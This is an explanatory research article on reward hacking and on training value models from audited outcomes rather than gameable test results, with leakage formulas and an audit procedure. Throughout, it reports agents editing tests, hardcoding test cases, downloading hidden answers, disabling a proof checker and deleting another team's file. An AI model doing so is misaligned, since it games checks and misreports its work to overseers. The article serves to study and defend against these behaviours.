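# Labeling a foresight model's training data with audited outcomes instead of the hackable training reward

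## How a foresight model comes to value reward hacks

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward, and training makes behavior that earned a high reward more likely. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. For agents that write software or operate a computer, an episode usually has many steps, and the reward often arrives only after the last one.

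A foresight model learns to predict the later success that follows from an action in a given situation. Developers can use its predictions as the agent's reward at each step, so that a useful early move earns credit immediately. The model learns from a record of past successes and failures. If that record counts cheating as success, the model learns to assign high value to the steps that lead to cheating. One remedy is to train the model on carefully checked outcomes.

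Training involves far more episodes than people could check, so developers use an automated signal, a reward computed without a person reviewing each episode. They run tests on the agent's code, have another language model grade the answer, or compare a final string with a stored one. In the usual setup for software repair, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes it, developers give the agent a bug report and an old version of the code from a public project, let it edit the code, and then run tests that fail on the old version and pass once the bug is fixed. Passing those tests approximates a correct repair, but an agent can also pass by deleting tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, or making the program exit early with a success status.

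*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. An exploit is a behavior that earns a high reward this way. A false pass is an episode that the automated signal counts as a success although the agent did not achieve the intended result.

Exploits appear regularly in current systems. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation organization METR, describes models that raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that its developers' coding agents obtained fixes that others had already published and built patches from them, and it warns that training can reinforce such habits. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites several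 reports of exploits becoming more complex and taking more steps.

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, whereas multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps. The early step is a setup action, which earns no reward by itself but makes a later exploit possible. An overseer who looks only at the setup action may find nothing wrong with it.

### How an early step acquires value

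When an agent passes the tests after thirty steps, reinforcement learning uses values to decide which steps deserve credit. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) considers a simple case in which the only reward comes at the end, and is 1 if the agent completed the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the value of a situation is then the probability that the agent will succeed from there. An intermediate step earns no reward, but the change it makes to that probability measures how much it helped.

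The same idea applies to an action. Its value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the probability of eventual success if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its usual behavior $\pi$. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, trained a model to predict this quantity for web shopping and two game-like environments. They argue that an agent's steps, unlike the steps of a mathematical proof, aren't clearly correct or incorrect, so a scorer should measure how far each one advances the agent toward its goal. Their example is an agent that wants to post a comment on a web page but has to log in first. Going to the login page takes it away from the page it needs, but a good value model gives this detour credit because the agent cannot post without it. A setup action likewise looks idle or neutral but helps the agent succeed later.

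Ordinary reinforcement learning builds this kind of foresight into the objective. In situation $s_i$ the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes the present reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\left(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The sum for a setup action at step 5 includes the reward from the exploit at step 30, so training can reinforce the setup even if nobody notices the connection.

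### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed cutting that connection. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes the sum over later rewards and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\left(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\right)$$

The term $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the present step, and $r^A$ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. The overseer can be a person, a group of people or another AI system.

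In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the two sources of farsightedness "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". Optimization finds any plan that earns high reward, including plans that no human anticipated. When the overseer's approval is the only source of foresight, training reinforces a plan only to the extent that each step looks useful to the overseer when the agent takes it. The paper supports this by proving that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state and its present rewards, but not anything that comes later. The agent can still gain reward by misleading the overseer about the present step, so single-step reward hacking remains. Another drawback is that an agent trained this way will not learn excellent plans that the overseer cannot recognize as excellent.

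The clearest of their experiments has two steps. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote code to solve the problem, and its main reward was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed. For the test-writing step, a fixed copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct. The rating deliberately excluded whether the tests together covered the whole problem, so a trivial test could be rated as highly as a demanding one.

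The researchers had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty reliable tests that did not affect the agent's reward. They told the agent in its prompt that it was a "bad programmer", because the model was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have improved it little. Both training methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also used the reward for the code to train the test-writing step, and MONA did not.

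Over ten random seeds for each method, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA but did badly on the reliable tests, where MONA scored higher. In the transcripts, after about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was asked to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The tests were all correct, and the code passed them. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. A small penalty on long code probably increased this difference, since returning the list unchanged takes fewer characters than sorting it.

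This is good evidence about the mechanism because the supervision was the same in both conditions. It is weaker evidence about realistic agents because the episodes had two steps and the researchers designed the task to make the exploit easy to see. MONA also did not prevent a single-step exploit. In some cases the agent wrote a long chain of conditions that returned the expected answer for each test, and the length penalty then removed the incentive to do this.

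### Why developers would fit the overseer to outcomes

The approval in the test-writing experiment came from a language model with a rubric. That works when the useful property of a step is easy to describe. In a longer task, the overseer must judge at step 5 what will matter at step 30, and good judgment of that kind is hard to find. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) illustrates the difficulty in a small gridworld where the agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score by pushing in two. In the data released by the MONA team, agents hacked in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary training, and in none under MONA when the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced that perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and one predicting hacked behavior, and rewarded the agent with the difference.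 The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, against 99.9 percent with perfect approval. These were short pilot runs, mostly with one seed, and an agent that usually fails has little chance to hack.

Realized outcomes, meaning what had happened by the end of each episode, are an obvious source of better foresight. They also cost less than having people label each step of an agent's work, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes as prohibitively expensive. Training already produces finished episodes, and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that these supply success labels at no extra cost.

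An overseer who predicts the future can also be manipulated into optimism. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, with a language model standing in for the human evaluator. When the evaluator rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' real utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products did not have. When the evaluator saw a simulation of the purchase's consequences before rating, utility rose along with satisfaction. That result concerns advice in conversation, and Farquhar and colleagues class the problem as single-step hacking. They want approval to stay independent of outcomes altogether, and multi-step hacking returned in one of their environments when they based approval on outcomes.

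A developer who trains a foresight model on outcomes usually runs many episodes, records the automated signal at the end of each, and fits the model to those records. In the version that Xi and colleagues use, the target for the last step is the environment's outcome reward. The targets for earlier steps combine that reward with the model's current predictions for neighboring steps, so the final result spreads backward through the episode over many updates. A false pass is recorded as a 1, just as a real success is. The 1 spreads back to the exploit and then to the setup action, and the model learns to predict success when that setup action appears again.

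False passes are not always rare among the episodes that earn reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a related setting with no foresight model, in which researchers trained a program-writing model directly on test results. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. In 11.9 to 13.9 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the reinforcement went to wrong code.

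### Leakage

How much of a prediction comes from false passes? Let $R$ be 1 if the automated signal counts the episode as a success, and let $C$ be 1 if the agent really achieved the intended result. A model that minimizes squared error on enough episodes predicts the average label for each situation and action. Since the labels are 0 and 1, that average is the probability of a pass, $\Pr(R=1\mid s,a)$. Some passes are real successes and the rest are false passes. The real successes that pass are all the real successes minus those that the signal wrongly rejects. Hence:

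$$\Pr(R{=}1\mid s,a)=\Pr(C{=}1\mid s,a)+\Pr(R{=}1,C{=}0\mid s,a)-\Pr(R{=}0,C{=}1\mid s,a)$$

The predicted value equals the probability that the agent truly succeeds, plus the probability of a false pass, minus the probability that the agent truly succeeds but the signal rejects it. Every term is conditional on the situation and the action. Leakage is the false-pass term.

Leakage differs from the model's total error because the last two terms can cancel. If an action truly succeeds in half of its episodes, with false passes in 10 percent and wrongly rejected successes in another 10 percent, the predicted value is 0.5. That is correct, but a fifth of it is leakage. Leakage also differs from what *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) calls the hack fraction, which is false passes divided by all passes. Leakage is false passes divided by all episodes that contain the action.

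Consider an agent choosing between two first actions. The honest action leads to true success in 60 percent of episodes and to failure in the rest, and the automated signal scores these episodes correctly. The setup action leads to true success in 10 percent of episodes, a false pass in 80 percent, and plain failure in 10 percent. The signal never rejects a true success.

| First action | True success | False pass | Plain failure | Value fitted to the automated signal | True value |
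|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Setup | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The model scores the setup action at 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and the honest action at 0.6, so an agent that follows it prefers the setup action. The honest action is actually better, because the setup action's true value is only 0.1 and the honest action's is 0.6. The extra 0.8 in the setup action's predicted value is leakage.

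The ranking depends on what the agent does afterward. If it followed through on the exploit only half as often, with ordinary failures replacing the other false passes, the false-pass probability would be 0.4, the setup action would score 0.5, and the honest action would win. The setup action scores higher once the false-pass probability exceeds 0.5. As the agent gets better at the exploit, the value of the setup action therefore rises, even though the action has not changed.

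Rewarding progress instead of the raw prediction doesn't change the ranking. If the agent currently picks each action half the time, its predicted chance of success before choosing is 0.75. The setup action then gains 0.15 and the honest action loses 0.15. With the true values, the starting prediction would be 0.35, and the honest action would instead gain 0.25.

MONA gives no protection here either. Its agent considers only the present step, but the 0.9 is the approval for that step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value function of an optimal policy, a MONA agent learns a policy that is also optimal for the underlying reward. They offer this as reassurance that a shortsighted agent can still be competent. When the underlying reward is a signal the agent can game, the same theorem implies that the agent will learn whichever exploit yields the most reward.

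In the example, the model is correct that the probability of a pass is 0.9. A larger network or more episodes would estimate that number more precisely but still rank the setup action first. The remedy is to change the labels so that the model predicts whether the agent achieved the intended result, rather than whether the automated signal counted the episode as a success. This requires audited labels, which are judgments of the realized outcome that someone makes by checking carefully, without relying on the automated signal. A model fitted to perfectly audited labels would score the two actions at 0.6 and 0.1.

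A comparison from software engineering gives this some support, although it did not involve deliberate exploits. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained critics from the same 4-billion-parameter language model to predict whether an agent's work succeeded. They measured how often a critic ranked a success above a failure, where 0.5 is chance. Critics trained only on unit-test results scored 0.48 at predicting whether a project would accept the agent's changes and 0.45 at predicting whether the agent's code would survive into the final version. The better of the critics trained with real-world outcomes scored 0.64 to 0.69. However, the unit-test critics were also trained on different tasks and far fewer episodes, so the labels were not the only difference. The unit-test critics did badly even at picking code that would pass tests.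 When one of them picked the best of eight attempts at benchmark problems, its choice passed 45.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for a random choice.

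## Measure how often the automated signal is wrong

Audited labels take time to make, so a developer should first run a pilot audit to estimate how often the automated signal is wrong. The developer draws a random sample of episodes the agent has already produced, has someone check what each one actually achieved, and compares that judgment with the automated verdict. The sample must include episodes that failed the automated check, so that the audit can find successes the signal wrongly rejected.

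Suppose the developer audits 200 episodes and gets these counts:

| | Audit finds success | Audit finds failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal counts a pass | 96 | 14 (false passes) | 110 |
| Signal counts a failure | 10 (wrongly rejected) | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 106 | 94 | 200 |

The automated signal is wrong on 24 of the 200 episodes, or 12 percent, even though its pass rate of 55 percent is close to the true success rate of 53 percent.

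The 14 false passes are 7 percent of all episodes, 12.7 percent of passes and 14.9 percent of failures. Published studies use all three denominators, so their figures are easy to confuse. The share of all episodes equals the leakage averaged over the agent's first actions, but it doesn't show which actions have the leakage. The share of passes is the hack fraction. The share of failures is usually called the false-positive rate, the chance that a failed attempt earns the reward. The false-negative rate is the share of true successes that the signal rejects, here 10 of 106, or 9.4 percent.

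False positive and false negative rates differ so much between automated signals that a developer cannot rely on rates measured for someone else's signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automated rewards. In one comparison on mathematics problems, a rule-based answer checker produced 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as judge produced 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives. The paper recommends reporting both rates with an interval, measured on the trained model's outputs at the start and end of training.

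### Why exploits grow and other errors mostly don't

A 7 percent false-pass rate can be nearly harmless or disastrous, depending on whether it comes from random noise, badly designed tests, or exploits.

An error is random noise if its probability depends only on whether the agent succeeded. A test machine that sometimes crashes is an example. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. A foresight model fitted to a signal with only random errors predicts

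$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,Q(s,a)$$

where $Q$ is the true probability of success. Take the honest action and the setup action from the earlier example, with true values of 0.6 and 0.1, and suppose that both error rates were 0.1 and purely random. The model would score the two actions at 0.58 and 0.18. The gap narrows, but the honest action stays ahead, and it does so whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1. Random false passes also become rarer as the agent improves, since there are fewer failures left to mislabel.

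In most experiments that train an agent directly on a noisy signal, the agent still learns. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) added synthetic errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python and found that they mainly slowed learning as long as the signal was better than chance. Some models tolerate errors less well than others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40 percent of the questions flipped, against 76 percent with correct rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent were flipped.

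A test that is too weak accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, and one that is too strict rejects the same correct program, so these errors don't average out. But they don't necessarily grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tracked false passes from weak tests over 400 training steps in three families of small models. The share of false passes was at its long-run level from the start, stayed flat in two families and declined in the third. The untrained models were already writing the same wrong programs. One likely reason the share didn't grow is that a correct program earns the same reward on the same task, so an unintentional mistake that passes has no advantage over a correct answer.

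That experiment also shows why a second, stricter set of tests can't replace an audit. The researchers counted a program as a false pass if it passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. When they examined all 2,821 rewarded false passes from the main model, they could verify only 47.6 percent as wrong code. The larger set was still useful for finding weak tests. Before training the model, they sampled 16 programs per task from it and counted how many passed only the original tests. This count predicted well which tasks would later produce false passes, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

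False passes can multiply during training even if the automated signal gets no worse, because the agent can repeat exploits, and they often earn the reward when honest work would fail. Suppose honest work passes half the time, an exploit always passes, and the agent starts out using the exploit in 1 percent of episodes. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is its advantage in average reward (here 0.5), those odds grow by a factor of 1.65 per round. The agent uses the exploit in 60 percent of episodes after ten rounds and in more than 99 percent after twenty. Real training proceeds at other speeds, and the exploit's advantage shrinks if honest work improves.

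Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this growth on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training language models to add and subtract decimals with errors planted in the answer checker. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code-like text with an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with an accurate checker. Training could collapse even when the false-positive rate started very low. Growth isn't inevitable, though. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger gave too small an advantage.

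Whether a badly designed test gets exploited depends on the agent. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 software-repair tasks without solving them, then ran each patch and the reference fix to compare their behavior. On 22.4 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one on 57.8 percent, with the same tests.

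Exploit rates can also rise sharply without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Exploit rates also depend on the agent's access to tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks it had solved. When the researchers blocked the site hosting the solutions, only 237 of those results held up. A pilot audit therefore applies only to the agent, tools and instructions it tested, and a developer who changes any of these should repeat it.

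The developer can start sorting the errors in a pilot audit by rerunning the automated check on the same output. If the verdict changes, the error is random noise. If it doesn't, someone has to read what the agent did and decide whether a bad test misjudged an honest attempt or the agent used a trick that would also work on other tasks.

### What reviewers found in coding benchmarks

In the largest published comparison of test results with human judgment, the standard was whether maintainers would accept the code, which is stricter than whether it works. METR reported in March 2026 that four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, had reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. The changes addressed 95 problems from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports. Five models wrote them, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet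 4.5. The maintainers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. In the main analysis they judged only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

Maintainers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own projects' past decisions. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68 percent. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 percent became an adjusted rate of 50 percent. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the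 tests, even after the adjustment.

The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It treats the maintainers' rejections of merged human work as noise that affects AI-written work in the same proportion. The 68 percent figure comes from only 47 changes, and METR's intervals don't account for the uncertainty from that small sample. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback.

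A change that a maintainer would not merge is not necessarily an exploit. A maintainer may reject a change that fixes the bug because the code is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions. If the intended result is a working fix, that change is a true success. Other rejected changes fail to fix the bug or break something else. These are false passes, but an agent can produce one through an honest mistake that the tests miss. A maintainer would also accept some exploits, such as code that the agent copied from the published fix.

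Rajan's audit of training data comes closer to counting false passes. It covered 873 agent-written patches from the data behind an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. When Rajan ran each patch beside the reference fix, 19.4 percent gave a different answer on a case that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different ordering of the output. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes, though the figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent depending on how Rajan combined different models' reviews. Because every patch had passed, this is a hack fraction. Some of the wrong fixes were plainly exploits, including one that recognized the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a table. Another wrong fix removed the security checks from a login service, which could have been carelessness.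 No person checked the labels, and the agents and tasks differed from METR's, so the gap between Rajan's 7 percent and METR's one half can't be attributed to the standard alone.

Two audits by OpenAI examined the tasks themselves and found mostly the opposite error, tests that rejected correct solutions rather than passing wrong ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description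 did not ask for. In one case, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covered only one of them. Another 5.1 percent had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. A model will often fail a problem whose tests reject correct work, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems were sound, the flawed share would be 82 of 500, or 16.4 percent. The selection also tends to exclude problems whose tests are too easy to pass, because a model would usually pass them, so the audit provides little evidence about false passes.

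This selection helps explain an apparent conflict with METR's results. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and would have merged a rejected change for only one of those problems. METR did not choose the 31 changes at random either. Also, OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had actually rejected one. Reviewers in a pilot audit make the same judgment as METR's maintainers, because a foresight model learns from the episodes that occurred.

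OpenAI's second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents judged 27.4 percent of the benchmark broken and the engineers 34.1 percent, so OpenAI put the figure at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, which may contain more flaws.

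Of the four main categories of flaw in that audit, only one leads directly to false passes, because its tests cover too little of the requested feature and can pass incomplete work. This was the main problem in 4.1 percent of all tasks according to the agent review and 9.4 percent according to the engineers. Most of the other flaws were overly strict tests, or instructions that left out or contradicted what the tests required, and these cause the signal to reject good work.

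Dan and colleagues later repaired the same benchmark and found a similar imbalance. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. By their own classification, 403 of these had defects that make correct solutions fail, while 56 had defects that make a task too easy or let incomplete work pass. These task counts are not error rates for episodes, because an overly strict test does damage only when the agent writes a correct solution that the test rejects, and an agent in training may exploit one lenient test thousands of times.

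### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures cheating itself in recent models. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same family and month, in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

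Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using. A signal that measured only free space would have counted the deletion as a success.

The individual estimates are uncertain because the scenarios span 11 environments and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a rate of 4.1 percent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Still, the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and no developer could guess where a new agent would fall in that range. The figures also describe finished models on Gray Swan's own scenarios, and an agent still being trained on one particular signal may behave quite differently.

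### What a clean audit leaves open

Finding no exploit in 100 randomly audited episodes does not rule out a problem. If exploits occur in a fraction $p$ of episodes and the audit catches every exploit in the episodes it checks, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 37 percent when $p$ is 1 percent. So the audit could easily miss the exploit from the earlier calculation, which the agent used in 1 percent of episodes at first and soon in almost all of them.

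The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

Finding zero exploits in 100 audits is therefore compatible with an exploit rate of about 3 percent, or 3,000 exploits in a training run of 100,000 episodes. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of audits closely approximates the exact formula. This limit applies to all episodes, while the hack fraction counts only passes. If 55 of the 100 audited episodes were passes, the hack fraction could be as high as 5.3 percent.

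The calculation assumes that episodes are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's errors on eight attempts at one problem, although differences in difficulty may account for part of it. If false passes were as strongly correlated, 100 audits in groups of eight attempts per task would be equivalent to about 21 independent audits under the standard correction for clustered samples, and the upper limit would be about 13 percent. A pilot audit should therefore sample one episode from each of many tasks where possible.

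Auditors also miss some false passes. Let $r$ be the audit recall, the share of false passes that an audit recognizes. An audit then finds an exploit in an episode with probability $rp$, and the upper limit becomes $0.03/r$. This limit is 4.2 percent for a recall of 0.7 and 5.9 percent for a recall of 0.5.

Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the exploits that auditors missed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to search for cheating and estimated how much the model missed by testing it on cheats that people had found by hand. Those cheats are likely to be easier to spot, and the institute still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat that its search tool reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases.

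How auditors search for cheating may greatly affect how much they find. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, individually audited more than 1,500 runs on security tasks and found cheating in over a third of the passes when the prompt did not forbid it. Earlier audits of such tasks found cheating in at most a few percent of successful runs. The models and prompts also differed, so missed cases may not explain the whole difference, but a recall figure based only on cheats found by an earlier search could be far too high.

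## Define the outcome and audit it

An audit's results depend on which evidence its reviewers use and what they count as success, such as a working fix or code that METR's maintainers would merge. A developer should choose the evidence and define success before anyone opens an episode.

In an invented coding episode, a function splits a restaurant bill and rounds each share down to a whole cent, so three people splitting $10.00 pay $3.33 each, one cent less than the bill in total. The agent's task, taken from a bug report, is to make the shares add up to the bill. The visible test splits $10.00 among three people. The agent makes the function add one cent to the first share whenever there are three people, and the test passes. An audit of this episode could go as follows.

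1. Before looking at the run, the reviewer writes down the intended result: for any bill and any number of people, the shares add up to the bill and differ by at most one cent. The reviewer also writes down what would not count, such as copying a published fix.
2. The reviewer rebuilds the work in a clean environment. This means taking only the source files the agent was supposed to change, putting them into a fresh copy of the project on a machine the agent never used, and taking all tests and settings from the original project.
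3. The reviewer runs tests the agent never saw. When three people split $20.00, rounding down loses two cents and the agent's code restores only one. When they split $9.00, nothing is missing, and the code charges them $9.01.
4. The reviewer reads the changes to the code and the log of the agent's actions. The special case for three people is easy to spot in the code.
5. The reviewer records pass, fail or undecided, with a reason. This episode fails because the shares add up only when exactly one cent was missing. Since the automated signal counted it as a success, it is a false pass.
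6. If the verdict contradicts the automated signal, or the reviewer can't decide, a second reviewer audits the episode without seeing the first verdict.

The written result in step 1 should come from the task description, not from the reference fix. Of the patches Rajan compared with reference fixes, 15 gave different answers because they followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

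### What the separate checks catch

Hidden tests catch fixes that work only on the visible examples, but they can miss a more general shortcut. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) withheld up to ten tests for each of 154 hard programming problems. In three cases, a coding agent passed every visible and hidden test with a method that did not solve the general problem. New tests can also reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block wrong patches, the reference fix also failed 61.9 percent of them. A reviewer should therefore run each new test on a correct solution before using it.

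The action log matters most when an agent gets the correct result in a forbidden way. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to match telecom records that referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Its output passed all ten tests. Another agent earned the same reward by writing a real matching program, so a reviewer could tell the two runs apart only by how each agent had produced its output. Reading only the start and end of a log is not enough, because in the 314 runs where the paper's annotators found cheating, the median first attempt to cheat came 60 percent of the way through the run.

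An attempt to cheat doesn't always produce a false pass. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model gave each of 1,300 long coding runs a suspicion score. A score of about 0.3 meant the agent had taken a first exploit-like step, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. Scores like these help a developer choose which runs to read, but a foresight model needs a label for what the agent achieved. Gabor and colleagues found one agent that edited the test script and still submitted a correct solution. If the outcome is defined only by the code's behavior, that episode passes, and the reviewer notes the edit in the reason for the label.

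Undecided episodes need their own category because guessing would add errors and dropping them would remove the hardest cases from the sample. The developer can then report a range. If reviewers find 14 false passes among 110 passes and can't decide another 6, the number of false passes is between 14 and 20, provided their other verdicts are correct.

Second reviews should also cover a random sample of episodes on which the first reviewer and the automated signal agree. Otherwise, an episode that both wrongly passed is never rechecked. In Rajan's audit of training data, the first AI reviewer marked 60 patches as wrong fixes. A second AI reviewer, which had not seen the first one's verdicts, marked 56 of those 60 as wrong, along with 32 other patches.

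### Evidence the agent could have altered

The agent in the bill-splitting episode might end its run by reporting that every test passes, and its log might contain a printout showing the same result. Both could be true, but the agent could also have produced them without fixing anything. An auditor can't tell a real success from a false pass using evidence that looks the same after either one.

Rebuilding the project doesn't always prevent this problem. In another case from *BenchShield*, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language whose core checker verifies proofs. It submitted a file that turned off this check and contained an invalid proof. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch in a separate environment, but the submitted file still turned off the check, so the grader awarded full marks. The reviewer in step 2 therefore takes settings from the original project.

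Zheng and colleagues also compared ways of isolating the grader, using the exploits they had collected. Running the grader in a separate environment closed the exploit routes in 82 to 95 percent of affected tasks for four kinds of weakness, including access to hidden answers and control over files the grader relies on. Giving each attempt a fresh environment closed none of them, presumably because agents tamper during the attempt. No kind of isolation helped when the success criterion was too weak or the grader counted an error as a pass.

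Records that the agent can't reach also make cheating easier to identify. Zheng and colleagues tested their auditing system, which uses records kept by the host machine, on 144 runs whose correct classification they knew, including replayed exploits and reference solutions. The system gave a verdict on 126 runs, was right on 96 percent of those, and certified no exploit run as valid. A language model given only the transcript and the final result was right 36 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen tasks for which the host machine's records were necessary, so the difference would probably be smaller on a random sample of tasks.

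The reviewer can still use what the agent wrote to reject its work, for example if its log shows it downloading the answers. But the reviewer should base a pass on evidence the agent could not change.

### Measure the auditors' errors

Auditors sometimes miss false passes, which lowers audit recall, and sometimes reject true successes. A developer can estimate how often each error occurs by mixing episodes with known outcomes into the auditors' queue without marking them.

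Suppose the developer adds 40 known false passes and 40 known successes. The reviewers recognize 28 of the false passes and wrongly reject 2 of the successes. Audit recall is 70 percent, and the wrongful rejection rate is 5 percent. With only 40 false passes, the 95 percent interval for recall runs from about 55 to 82 percent.

These rates can correct an audit's totals. Let $f$ be the true share of passes that are false, $r$ the audit recall and $w$ the wrongful rejection rate. The share of passes that the audit rejects is

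$$q = rf + w(1-f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\frac{q-w}{r-w}$$

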